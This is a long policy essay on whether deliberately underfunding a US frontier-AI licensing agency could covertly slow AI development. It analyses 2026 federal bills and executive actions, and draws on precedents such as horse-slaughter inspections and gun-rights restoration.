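# Deliberately underfunding an AI licensing agency to slow frontier AI

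## Licences, budgets and the state of frontier AI rules

An AI licensing law would forbid companies to train or release the most capable AI models without a government agency's approval. The agency would need paid staff to review applications. If the US Congress passed such a law but gave the agency little or no money, approvals would come late or not at all, and AI development might slow even though no legislator had openly voted to slow it. People who want slower development could try to create this situation deliberately. Their chances would depend on the wording of the law, how Congress funds agencies, and existing rules.

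Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the leading American ones. Licensing them was not a fringe idea, at least in 2023. OpenAI itself openly argued for licences that year, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from a Washington think tank.

### What a licence requirement is

A licence requirement forbids an activity until an agency approves it. The usual comparison is with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale in the United States. A drug company tests a molecule on animals and then on people, sends the FDA a large dossier of results, and waits for a decision. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. They define it as a regulator requiring a firm to run tests before it takes a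 further step, then using the results to decide whether to allow that step. For AI, the step could be training a model, releasing it, or running a large data centre.

Under a pure disclosure rule, unlike a licensing rule, a company can release a model as soon as it has published the required documents, even if no official has read them. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

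Liability applies later still. A company can release what it likes, but it pays damages if the product causes harm. Enforcing this requires an injured party and a court, but not a regulator.

Because of these differences, companies can carry on if the officials who receive disclosures lose their budget and reports pile up unread, but they may have to stop if the officials who grant licences lose theirs. Carpenter and Ezell say the main burden of approval regulation is the experiments that firms must run, not the agency's decision. That is plausible if the agency has enough reviewers. If it doesn't, the wait could become the larger burden, and waiting produces no new information about whether a product is safe.

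### The default rule

The "may" in "may have to stop" hangs on the default rule: what the law says happens if the agency does nothing.

The effect of leaving a licensing agency without staff depends on what the law says happens when the agency doesn't act. Suppose a company finishes a model and applies for a licence on 1 March, but the agency has nobody to review the application. If the law requires the agency's written approval before release, the model will still be unreleased a year later. If the law instead allows release 90 days after applying unless the agency objects, the company can release the model on 30 May.

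Politicians could describe both versions as licensing, but underfunding the agency slows the activity if it is forbidden until the agency acts, and frees it if the agency's inaction counts as approval. A campaigner who wanted a slowdown but ended up with the second version would get a three-month pause per model and no safety review, arguably a worse result than a properly funded agency would have given.

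A deadline changes the default only if the statute also treats the agency's silence as approval. Congress could order the agency to decide every application within 180 days, but if the law otherwise forbids the activity without a licence and the agency misses the date, the company still has no licence, though it could perhaps sue.

### Two votes, one for the agency and one for the money

Congress normally creates an agency with one law and pays for it with another. The first, called an authorisation, creates a programme or agency and permits money to be spent on it. The second, called an appropriation, supplies the money, and under the Constitution no money may leave the Treasury without one. The titles of bills can be misleading. For example, the Congressional Record prints an amendment to a defence bill whose stated purpose is "to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027", but this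 wording only permits a later law to provide the money and does not itself let the Pentagon spend any.

Different congressional committees write the law that requires a licence and the law that funds the licensing agency. The requirement can stay in force indefinitely, while the agency's operating money typically needs renewing every year. Congress can therefore pass the requirement and then fail to fund the agency, even if nobody set out to weaken it. Members who backed a popular safety bill may find months later that the new agency is competing with veterans' hospitals for the same money. When Congress can't agree on a budget, it often passes a stopgap that continues last year's spending, which includes nothing for an agency that didn't exist last year.

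For anyone who wants a licensing agency with no budget, passing the licensing law is also harder than blocking the funding. The law needs the approval of both chambers and the president, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. A single chamber can keep money out of a spending bill by refusing to agree to it.

### Licensing without a statute

As of early December 2026, that first vote has not happened. No federal statute requires a licence to train or release a frontier model, and Tam notes that the congressional proposals for mandatory rules have yet to become law. The United States instead has a set of arrangements that the executive branch put together over the summer.

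In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), it asked developers to voluntarily submit models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". The order also stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

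Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, barring foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthropic found this so complex to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. They stayed down for nearly three weeks. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying publicly that the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the announcement with the words "Bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but declined to publish it.

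The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* that the White House now acts as a licensing agency would, by determining which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime. In its view, the export controls on Anthropic also served as a threat to other AI companies, which is why OpenAI agreed to a "voluntary" request.

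Cato reaches the same conclusion from the opposite end of politics. It dislikes FDA-style approval for AI in general, so it has no interest in promoting a licence, yet it calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than an openly declared one. The FDA has an established process and must decide on technical grounds, and a regime set up by Congress would have to publish its reasons and hear appeals. Cato complains that in the summer of 2026 outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough.

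Both arguments are weakest on coercion. OpenAI's statement establishes that the government asked and the company complied. The timing, two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, makes fear a reasonable explanation, but neither think tank has evidence of what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused. "Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of how these particular releases went, but a less accurate one of the law.

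The default rule is unclear here too. On paper, a company may go ahead if the government doesn't respond, but OpenAI waited for approval. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell what a company should do if the reviewers never reply. Even without a licensing statute, a shortage of reviewers could conceivably hold up releases already.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Several bills would create a more formal system. The most detailed public text is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have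 to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" one, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary.

The bill would require licences for assessors, but no developer would need approval for a model. A developer's duty to hire an assessor would begin one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an assessor with room for clients, or 90 days after the developer reaches the "very large" tier, whichever is later. If Congress left the Under Secretary's office unstaffed, nobody could license an assessor, so the duty would never begin and most of the bill would have little effect.

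Emergency restrictions also end if officials do nothing. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The initial order lapses after at most 45 days, and a final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding.

One clause of the FRONTIER Act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid a fee. A lawyer might stretch this to argue that, with nobody in post to take the statement or set the fee, no large developer could lawfully operate. Even so, the clause would do little to slow them. The Act gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a model on the basis of the statement, and the specific penalty for not having a statement is $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year, for companies that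 have spent a billion dollars or more on AI.

The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the main sets of regulations but specifies no consequence for missing that deadline. The Secretary would have 30 days to decide a developer's challenge to an initial emergency order and 14 days to answer a request to lift an order.

The FRONTIER Act makes little provision for funding. The Under Secretary must charge fees to cover the cost of running the register, but not the office's other work. The bill doesn't provide for the office to keep those fees, and federal fees generally go to the Treasury unless a statute provides otherwise. The bill also doesn't authorise appropriations for the rest of the work. Congress could still choose to fund the office through the Commerce Department's ordinary budget. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists the committees that received the bill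 as the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, neither of which writes the spending bills.

The July text would make the emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent a repeat of what happened in June, but the next administration might equally cite a different reason for restricting a model.

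Anthropic circulated a draft bill of its own in October. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, the bill would let the federal government block releases that pose imminent threats of mass casualties or severe economic harm. Developers would have to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a security programme. They would not need permission to release a model, so here too an agency without staff would let models through. The article mentions no deadline for a federal decision and no funding for the staff who would make it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A Senate draft from September also combined a power to block models with a duty of care for AI companies, according to a Reuters report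 described in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

### What changed in November and December

Until the autumn, the leading proposals all let companies proceed if the agency did not act, so underfunding it would not have slowed them. That is no longer true of every serious bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. It describes the bill as "a full-on licensing regime" that in effect formalises what the Trump administration already does. If the final text forbids release until the agency acts, leaving the agency unstaffed could halt releases.

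A second new proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, has sponsors in both parties. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. It would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, an explicit power to slow AI development by limiting how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. The center's budget would determine how much of this work it could do. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

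Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. The July version would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Her outline of 19 November would keep stronger state protections in place, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to require AI companies to hold federal charters, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies worth $1 billion or more, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would need approval from Congress. A new authority, funded by charter fees, would approve smaller companies and oversee compliance. Her plan is still a framework and has not been introduced as a bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and allies in the House are pushing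 to ban superintelligence and require permits for advanced AI development, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*.

A White House body, the SI (Super Intelligence) Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

The bills have better prospects than they did in the summer because Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections on 3 November. They took at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres had strongly influenced the choice of more than half of voters. From January, Democrats will chair the committees that would write a licensing law and those that would fund it.

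Democrats will not control the White House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan bills but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. Fifty-six senators are four short of the 60 normally needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of a full House, so a licence requirement in the next two years probably needs either Trump's signature or votes from many Republicans.

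## What the strategy is and what it is not

If a licensing law did win those votes, its agency could still end up short of staff for any number of dull reasons, most of them nothing to do with slowing AI. A deliberate strategy is much narrower. For someone to be following it, four conditions have to hold together:

1. The law forbids companies to train or release a frontier model until the agency approves.
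2. The agency can't keep up with applications, because it has too little money or none.
3. Someone sought that shortage in order to slow AI.
4. That person concealed the aim, and gave legislators and the public a different reason.

The funding shortage can be total or partial. With an unfunded licence, the law requires developers to hold a licence, but the government pays nobody to grant one. If the licence is thinly funded, the agency decides fewer applications than it receives. For example, if 40 applications arrive each year and the staff can decide 25, the backlog of undecided applications grows by 15 a year.

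The strategy is something people follow, and the same bill can have both honest and covert supporters. A senator may back a licensing bill because she wants models tested, while the campaigner who helped draft it is counting on the agency having too few staff to issue licences promptly. Anyone can check the wording of a law and the size of a budget, but it is much harder to find out what a supporter wanted and whether they hid it.

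### Taking away one condition at a time

If the law lets companies proceed when the agency does nothing, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act does, an agency without staff wouldn't slow anyone down, and opponents of regulation would have good reason to underfund it. A small budget alone therefore doesn't show what the people behind it intended. Even guessing their intent requires knowing whether companies may proceed when the agency doesn't act.

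If the law does forbid release without a licence, an agency with all the reviewers it needs might still slow releases, because the required tests take months or because it turns many models down. The cause would then be strict rules rather than a lack of funding. These delays may cost companies as much as a queue would, but a company can reduce them by running the tests and fixing what fails. At an underfunded agency, more testing doesn't help if there is no one to review the results.

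In the broad sense, a covert slowdown strategy is any measure that someone seeks in order to slow AI while giving a different reason for it. Underfunding a licensing agency is one example. A sponsor could also seek strict tests because they slow AI, while telling everyone that the tests are only about safety. Or a campaigner who wants to slow AI and doesn't care about water could fight a data centre over its water use.

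If nobody intended the shortage, it comes from neglect or bad luck. Congress might fund the agency through a stopgap budget for a year. Or the agency might hire enough staff to review 20 applications a year and receive 60, because developers start filing one for every update. A company waiting for a license would have trouble telling either case from deliberate underfunding.

Someone may also want the agency underfunded for reasons unrelated to the speed of AI. A legislator might be trying to cut the deficit. A company that already has its licence might quietly lobby against hiring more reviewers because its rivals are still waiting for theirs. This lobbying would be deliberate and concealed, and it would slow AI, but its goal would be market share.

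Without the concealment, the strategy is an open moratorium or something close to one. A member of Congress could propose an appropriations rider (a clause in a spending law that bars the use of funds for a named purpose) forbidding the agency to spend anything on granting licences, and tell her colleagues that she wants AI to slow down. This would hold companies up as much as the covert version, but her colleagues would know that they were voting on whether to slow AI.

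A group that has called for a pause on its front page for years can't really hide that it wants slower AI, but it can still hide what it is doing about the agency's budget. If its staff ask a friendly legislator to cut the number of reviewers, citing the deficit as their reason, they are concealing their purpose on the vote that matters.

### Wanting a shortage and expecting one

Anyone who has watched Congress set up a new agency might expect an AI licensing agency to be short of staff too. Expecting a shortage is different from seeking one, but it can be hard to tell which a person is doing, especially if they don't say.

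Imagine that Ruth, Martin and Dave all lobby for the same licensing bill, and all expect the agency to get half the reviewers it needs. Ruth tells legislators this and asks for more money. She doesn't get it, but supports the bill anyway because she thinks some reviews are better than none. Martin also wants the reviews, but he doesn't mention the likely queue of applications because doing so might cost the bill votes. Dave wants the queue and doesn't care about the reviews.

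Someone then offers an amendment that charges applicants a user fee to pay for the agency's reviews, set high enough for the agency to hire everyone it needs. Ruth is delighted, and Martin is pleased too, since he was only putting up with the shortage. Only Dave, who loses interest in the bill or starts looking for a way to kill the amendment, is following the strategy.

Philosophers make much the same distinction in the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause it intentionally. Martin isn't entirely blameless, because he is withholding a fact that legislators would probably want before they vote. But unlike Dave, he has no reason to resist a bigger budget.

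Many people would want both the reviews and the delay, and might not know which mattered more to them. It probably makes sense to look at whether hoping for a shortage changed what a person did, such as leaving a fee out of the draft, arguing for a smaller budget, or passing over a better-funded alternative. Even this can mislead, because someone may oppose user fees out of concern that an agency funded by AI companies will become too friendly to them.

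### What each actor can do

Dave is an advocate with no vote, so he can't create the licence requirement or the shortage on his own. He can suggest wording, supply arguments and encourage members to spend their effort elsewhere when the budget comes up. If he is a registered lobbyist, US law requires him to disclose his clients and the issues he lobbies on, but not his motives.

The bill's sponsor has the most influence over the text, at least at the start, including the default rule, any deadline, any user fee and the amount that the bill authorises. A sponsor could use any of these provisions to create a shortage, but the text would be public. Colleagues often won't read the whole bill and have to trust the sponsor's explanation of it, so a sponsor who gives a false reason is misleading the people whose votes make the law. The sponsor can't decide how much money the agency gets without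 also having some influence over the spending bills.

Appropriators, the members of Congress who write the spending bills, have the most direct control over the agency's funding, and can generally give a new agency nothing without breaking any law. They also have the most plausible excuse, because every budget gets more requests than it can fund. They could adopt the strategy years after Congress passed the licensing law, even if the law's original sponsors wanted a working agency.

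An agency head could ask Congress for too little, leave posts empty or take years to write the rules. But an agency head has duties that others who might use this strategy don't. Officials must carry out the law, and under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 the executive branch generally can't refuse to spend money just because it dislikes the programme.

The agency head also usually answers to the president. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). His appointee seems unlikely to delay licences in order to slow AI, or to keep the job for long after trying it. For the next two years, the plausible route is through Congress.

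A new agency starts with no money, so a single well-placed appropriator may be able to underfund it just by putting other priorities first. This makes the strategy easier to carry out than most legislative schemes, and it may leave little evidence.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders is pushing with allies in the House comes close to having the right machinery. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, and pause work on "advanced" AI in the meantime. (It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so they would have to introduce it again.)

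Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The bill is therefore a moratorium followed by a licence requirement, both of which forbid by default.

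The pause ends when the department is ready, but accounts differ on what "ready" means. According to Stan, the department must be "fully staffed" and have set clear rules. Sanders and Casar write in their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that the regulator must be "up and running" and have established clear rules and model review processes. The summary gives no deadline or budget for this, though a single page could easily leave those out.

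If the bill became law on 1 March and that year's spending bills contained nothing for the department, the pause would still begin that day. The department would exist in law but have nobody to write its rules or set up its reviews, so the conditions for ending the pause would remain unmet. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, the pause would last until somebody funded the department and it did its work, or until Congress changed the law. An appropriator who wanted a permanent pause would only have to keep the department's funding out of each year's spending bills.

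The effect of thin funding is less predictable because it depends largely on what "fully staffed" means. If it means filling every post the department needs for its duties, a department with money for half of them could never end the pause. If it means filling every post Congress has paid for, a department with a budget for 50 people is fully staffed once it has hired 50. An administration that disliked the pause would presumably prefer the second reading. It could fill the 50 posts, publish a short set of lenient rules and announce that advanced AI development may resume. Since the bill would leave ending the pause to the executive branch, a president who wanted to go faster might end it with a small budget, but would struggle to do so with none.

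If the pause did end that way, a small budget would cause delays again at the next stage, because fifty people would have to review the development plans, grant the charters and approve the models before deployment. If they couldn't keep up, the moratorium would have become an underfunded licensing system.

The permanent ban on superintelligence doesn't depend on the department's budget in the same way, because no official could lift it. The summary defines superintelligence as an AI system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that could easily be modified to match human performance would also count.

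However, enforcement would suffer without money. The department is supposed to monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities, but it would have no staff to do either. The bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty". The Justice Department could presumably still prosecute violations, but it would have to find out about them first. An unstaffed department would therefore hold back companies that obey the law, but might do much less to stop one willing to train a model in secret.

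The bill as its sponsors have presented it, however, isn't a covert strategy, because they have been open about wanting a slowdown. A legislator who voted for it could not credibly complain later that nobody had mentioned one. Sanders said he wanted to "immediately pause the development of increasingly powerful AI" in the 3 September announcement of the bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. His statement at the introduction, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, compared the industry to drivers racing towards a cliff who ought to hit the brakes. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" he said in an interview quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

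An appropriator could still misuse the pause. The sponsors call it temporary, and some members might vote for it expecting it to last about a year. If an appropriator then kept the department empty to make the pause permanent, and blamed a tight budget, the slowdown would be public but its intended length would be secret. Those members could fairly blame the appropriator, and could blame the sponsors only if they had planned it too.

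The bill's reception also suggests why someone might be tempted to hide a slowdown. The Los Angeles Times gave it long odds in the then Republican-controlled Congress, although an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer had publicly endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but stopped short of endorsing the ban, telling Roll Call that his group wanted "a more measured approach". People with his position might well support a licensing agency while rejecting a pause. A covert campaigner who needed votes would try to win theirs by describing a pause as a licensing agency.

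### The data-centre moratorium

Sanders had already proposed a different kind of halt in March, when he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate as S. 4214. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of sites used to develop or run AI models at scale, and of sites above 20 megawatts with very dense server racks or liquid cooling. Existing data centres could keep operating, so companies could still train models on the computers they already had.

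Only Congress, not an agency, could end this moratorium. It would last until Congress passed laws meeting a list of conditions, and one of those laws would have to state expressly that the moratorium was over. One condition is that the federal government must review and approve AI products before release. Others require that workers share in the economic gains, that new data centres don't raise anyone's electricity bill or worsen climate change, and that local communities can reject these data centres.

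The moratorium bill has no funding clause and hardly needs one. The Energy Secretary would need staff to publish the required quarterly reports on data centres and to carry out any inspections, but the building ban doesn't depend on those reports. Cutting the Energy Department's budget to nothing wouldn't change the length of the moratorium. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by contrast, members of Congress could prolong the pause by leaving a line out of a spending bill, which attracts much less attention than refusing to pass a law.

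The list of conditions is also weaker than it looks. A later Congress with enough votes could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. It could also meet the condition on product approval by passing a law that requires approval, and then not fund the reviewers. Construction would restart, but new models would wait for approval with nobody to review them. An unfunded licence for models would then have replaced an openly declared moratorium on buildings, perhaps without anybody intending it.

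As for concealment, the bill's own findings quote the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The findings and the press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, also quote industry leaders on slowing down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for instance, said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed down too.

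The bill has so many aims that supporters could still be selective about which ones they mention. A senator might talk to voters only about electricity prices while backing the moratorium solely because it would slow AI. Her slowdown strategy would be covert even though the bill is open about its purpose, and it would not involve any agency's budget.

### Proposals and accusations

Nothing in the sponsors' summary or announcements of the superintelligence bill suggests a plan to leave the new department unstaffed. The objections in Roll Call's report are about other things, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, had pushed back on a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Nobody quoted in the report accuses him or Sanders of hiding anything.

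Anyone who publicly recommended the covert version would reveal the aim they needed to hide, so people who meant to try it would have good reason to discuss it only in private. The lack of public proposals is therefore poor evidence that nobody is considering the strategy, though it doesn't suggest that anyone is. People can also discuss in public whether the strategy would work without intending to try it, and a critic could later quote that discussion against campaigners who had never read it.

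If Congress ever passes a licensing law and the agency falls behind, companies waiting for licenses could easily claim that the delay was planned, and they could quote Sanders and many others who want AI to slow down. The quotations would be genuine, but they would show only that some supporters openly wanted a slowdown, not that anyone had planned the delay.

To prove the charge, an accuser would need evidence that a particular person wanted the agency short of staff in order to slow AI and told people something else. An email asking a colleague to drop the user fee so that a queue builds up would be enough if its sender had also given a speech promising quick and thorough reviews. Late licences and a well-known wish for slower AI wouldn't prove it, because an ordinary budget shortfall could also delay licences under someone who held that wish.

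## Permits that no one was funded to grant

Congress has cut off the money for legally required permits before, in fights over horse slaughter, gun ownership, embryo editing and nuclear waste. These cases give some idea of how an unfunded AI licence might fare. An agency got round one spending ban on the day it took effect, while another ban held for more than 30 years.

### Horse slaughter

In 2005 three foreign-owned plants in the United States slaughtered horses and sold the meat abroad as food and domestically to zoos and researchers. Under the Federal Meat Inspection Act, they couldn't legally slaughter a horse unless an Agriculture Department inspector had examined it before it entered the plant.

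Members of Congress who opposed the trade added a clause to the agriculture spending law for fiscal 2006, enacted on 10 November 2005. Starting 120 days later, the clause barred the department from using the law's money for "the salaries or expenses of personnel to inspect horses" (quoted in the federal court ruling *Humane Soc. of US v. Johanns*, Kollar-Kotelly, 2007).

The amendment's supporters were open about its purpose. Representative John Sweeney, a New York Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, said Congress had passed it by a landslide in both chambers "to end this practice", according to Fox News' *Congress Fails to End Horse Slaughter*. The Chronicle of the Horse reported that supporters hoped the plants would have to shut.

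Thirteen days after the law passed, the plants asked the department to let them pay for the inspections themselves, and it agreed. Its new rule took effect on 10 March 2006, the same day as the bar. The department skipped the usual advance notice and comment period, saying that the plants would otherwise have to stop operating.

To do this, the department had to get around a second law, the Meat Inspection Act. That Act requires the government to pay for inspections, so the department couldn't bill the plants under it. It relied instead on the Agricultural Marketing Act, which covers voluntary inspections for a fee, although a plant could only decline these inspections by closing.

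Sweeney called the rule "a direct defiance of congressional intent", and about 40 members of Congress signed a letter of protest. But the department had some support from Congress. According to dvm360's *Horse slaughter debate continues*, the House and Senate negotiators who settled the spending law had written that the clause restricted only appropriated funds and that the department still had a duty to provide inspections. Their explanation left a way around the clause that opponents of slaughter had won.

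The Humane Society and other plaintiffs sued. In March 2006 Kollar-Kotelly refused to block the rule while the case went on. She also dismissed the claim that the rule violated the spending bar. She found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they were not the sort of people entitled to sue over that violation. The fee-paid rule stayed in force for another year.

She struck it down in March 2007 for a different reason. Federal agencies must consider the environmental effects of major decisions before making them, and the department hadn't done so. The department argued that it had only changed who paid for the inspections. The judge replied that the plants would have closed without the new rule, so the rule was the legal cause of any pollution they went on to produce. The spending bar indirectly helped the plaintiffs by turning a routine inspection programme into a new decision that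 needed an environmental review.

State laws also did much to stop horse slaughter. In January 2007 an appeals court upheld a 1949 Texas ban on slaughtering horses to sell their meat for human consumption. The Horse's *Court Blocks Horse Meat Inspections* reports that the ruling forced two plants to scale back. Illinois, where the third plant was, passed its own ban that year. The defendants appealed the federal ruling, but an appeals court dismissed the case as moot, according to the Animal Welfare Institute.

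Congress later extended the spending ban to fee-paid inspections. It dropped the ban in late 2011 and restored it in January 2014. In between, several companies tried to start slaughtering horses, but lawsuits held them up until the ban returned. A spending clause normally lasts only a year, so its supporters have to keep getting it renewed.

### Gun rights after a felony

Federal law forbids people with felony convictions to possess guns, but section 925(c) lets them apply to have their gun rights restored. The Treasury Secretary was originally responsible for deciding these applications and delegated the job to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF). An applicant had to show that he was unlikely to be dangerous and that restoring his rights would not harm the public interest.

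In 1992 Congress barred ATF from spending its money to "investigate or act upon" applications to restore federal gun rights. The next year it let ATF act on applications from corporations again, but kept the bar for individuals. The ban on felons having guns and the right to apply for relief from it both remained law.

The committees behind the funding bar gave their reasons in public reports, which government lawyers Olson, McCallum and colleagues later quoted to the Supreme Court in *United States v. Bean*. The Senate committee wrote that ATF spent about 40 staff-years annually on the applications and should spend that time on violent crime. It added that a wrong decision could have "devastating consequences for innocent citizens". In 1995, the House committee wrote that felons should not get their gun rights back at all.

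The Violence Policy Center (2002), which pushed for the bar, took credit for it in a press release, saying Congress cut off the money after the group published a study of felons who had regained their gun rights. One was a man who pleaded guilty in 1981 to conspiring to transport explosives for a terrorist plot. ATF restored his rights four years later.

A covert campaigner might give a reason like the Senate committee's point about staff time, but the committee's point appeared in the same paragraph as the real objection, so senators could weigh both.

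Thomas Bean, a gun dealer, challenged the funding bar in court. After a gun show in Laredo, Texas, in 1998, he and three associates drove into Mexico with about 200 rounds of ammunition in the back of his car. He said he had left them there by accident. A Mexican court sentenced him to five years in prison, and he served about five months in Mexican and US prisons. He lost his gun rights in the United States because of the conviction, and when he applied to get them back, ATF returned his application unprocessed.

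Bean asked a federal court in Texas to decide the application itself. The court found that he wasn't dangerous and restored his rights, and an appeals court agreed. The appeals judges reasoned that denying an agency money was not a clear enough way to suspend a right that Congress had left in the statute, especially after so many years. Six other appeals courts had reached the opposite conclusion.

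In *United States et al. v. Bean* (2002), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled against Bean. The statute let a court review an application that the Secretary had "denied", but the spending bar stopped ATF from either granting or denying Bean's application, so he had no denial to appeal.

Olson and colleagues had also argued that Bean should lose even if a court could review ATF's failure to decide, because an agency that obeys a spending law is not acting arbitrarily. The justices didn't need this argument, but it would help an AI agency with an explicit rider more than one that had run short of money.

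An AI developer could end up in Bean's position if the licensing statute let companies appeal only a refusal. Congress could easily prevent that by letting applicants sue when the agency misses its deadline, though campaigners who want a long queue would presumably prefer that it didn't.

The spending bar held up in court, but a government reorganisation later created a way around it. While Bean's case was pending, his lawyers suggested that the Treasury Secretary could decide applications himself, since the bar covered only ATF's money. The Justice Department told the Supreme Court that the Secretary couldn't, partly because a standing order had given the job to ATF. Soon afterwards, Congress moved ATF to the Justice Department, and the Attorney General took over the power to restore gun rights.

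Gun Owners of America's *DOJ Allows Federal Gun Rights Restoration for First Time Since 1992* (2025) reports that the Justice Department withdrew ATF's authority over applications to restore gun rights in March 2025, about two months after Trump returned to office. The department finalised a rule for a new application process on 17 August 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its Pardon Attorney, who normally handles clemency requests, now runs the process. *30M Americans Can Now Apply to Get Their Guns Back*, from the advocacy outlet Gun Talk, welcomes the move as a way around the spending bar.

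Under the timetable in *Federal Firearm Rights Restoration*, the Justice Department would take applications from invited applicants from 25 September, from the first 5,000 members of the public from 4 November, and from 500 more from 4 January 2027, when it would start charging a fee. The programme is thinly funded, or at least heavily rationed. According to Gun Talk's headline, 30 million people could apply.

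A court might still decide that the transfer breaks the spending law, if someone with standing sues. Either way, Congress left the executive branch an opening when it barred one bureau from spending money on the work but left the power with a cabinet secretary. Similarly, if a statute gave AI licensing power to the Commerce Secretary and Congress underfunded the office that normally used it, the Secretary might transfer the work to an office that had money.

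### Embryo editing

The horse and gun laws both forbade an activity until an official approved it. Under US rules on drug trials, by contrast, a company must apply to the FDA before testing a new drug in people, but it may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency orders it to wait. The same procedure would apply to a clinic that wanted to start a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo.

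Suppose Congress wanted to stop embryo editing and told the FDA to spend nothing on reviewing applications for it. If a clinic applied on 1 March, nobody would read the application, so nobody would order the clinic to wait, and it could go ahead on 31 March. Congress would have made embryo editing easier than before.

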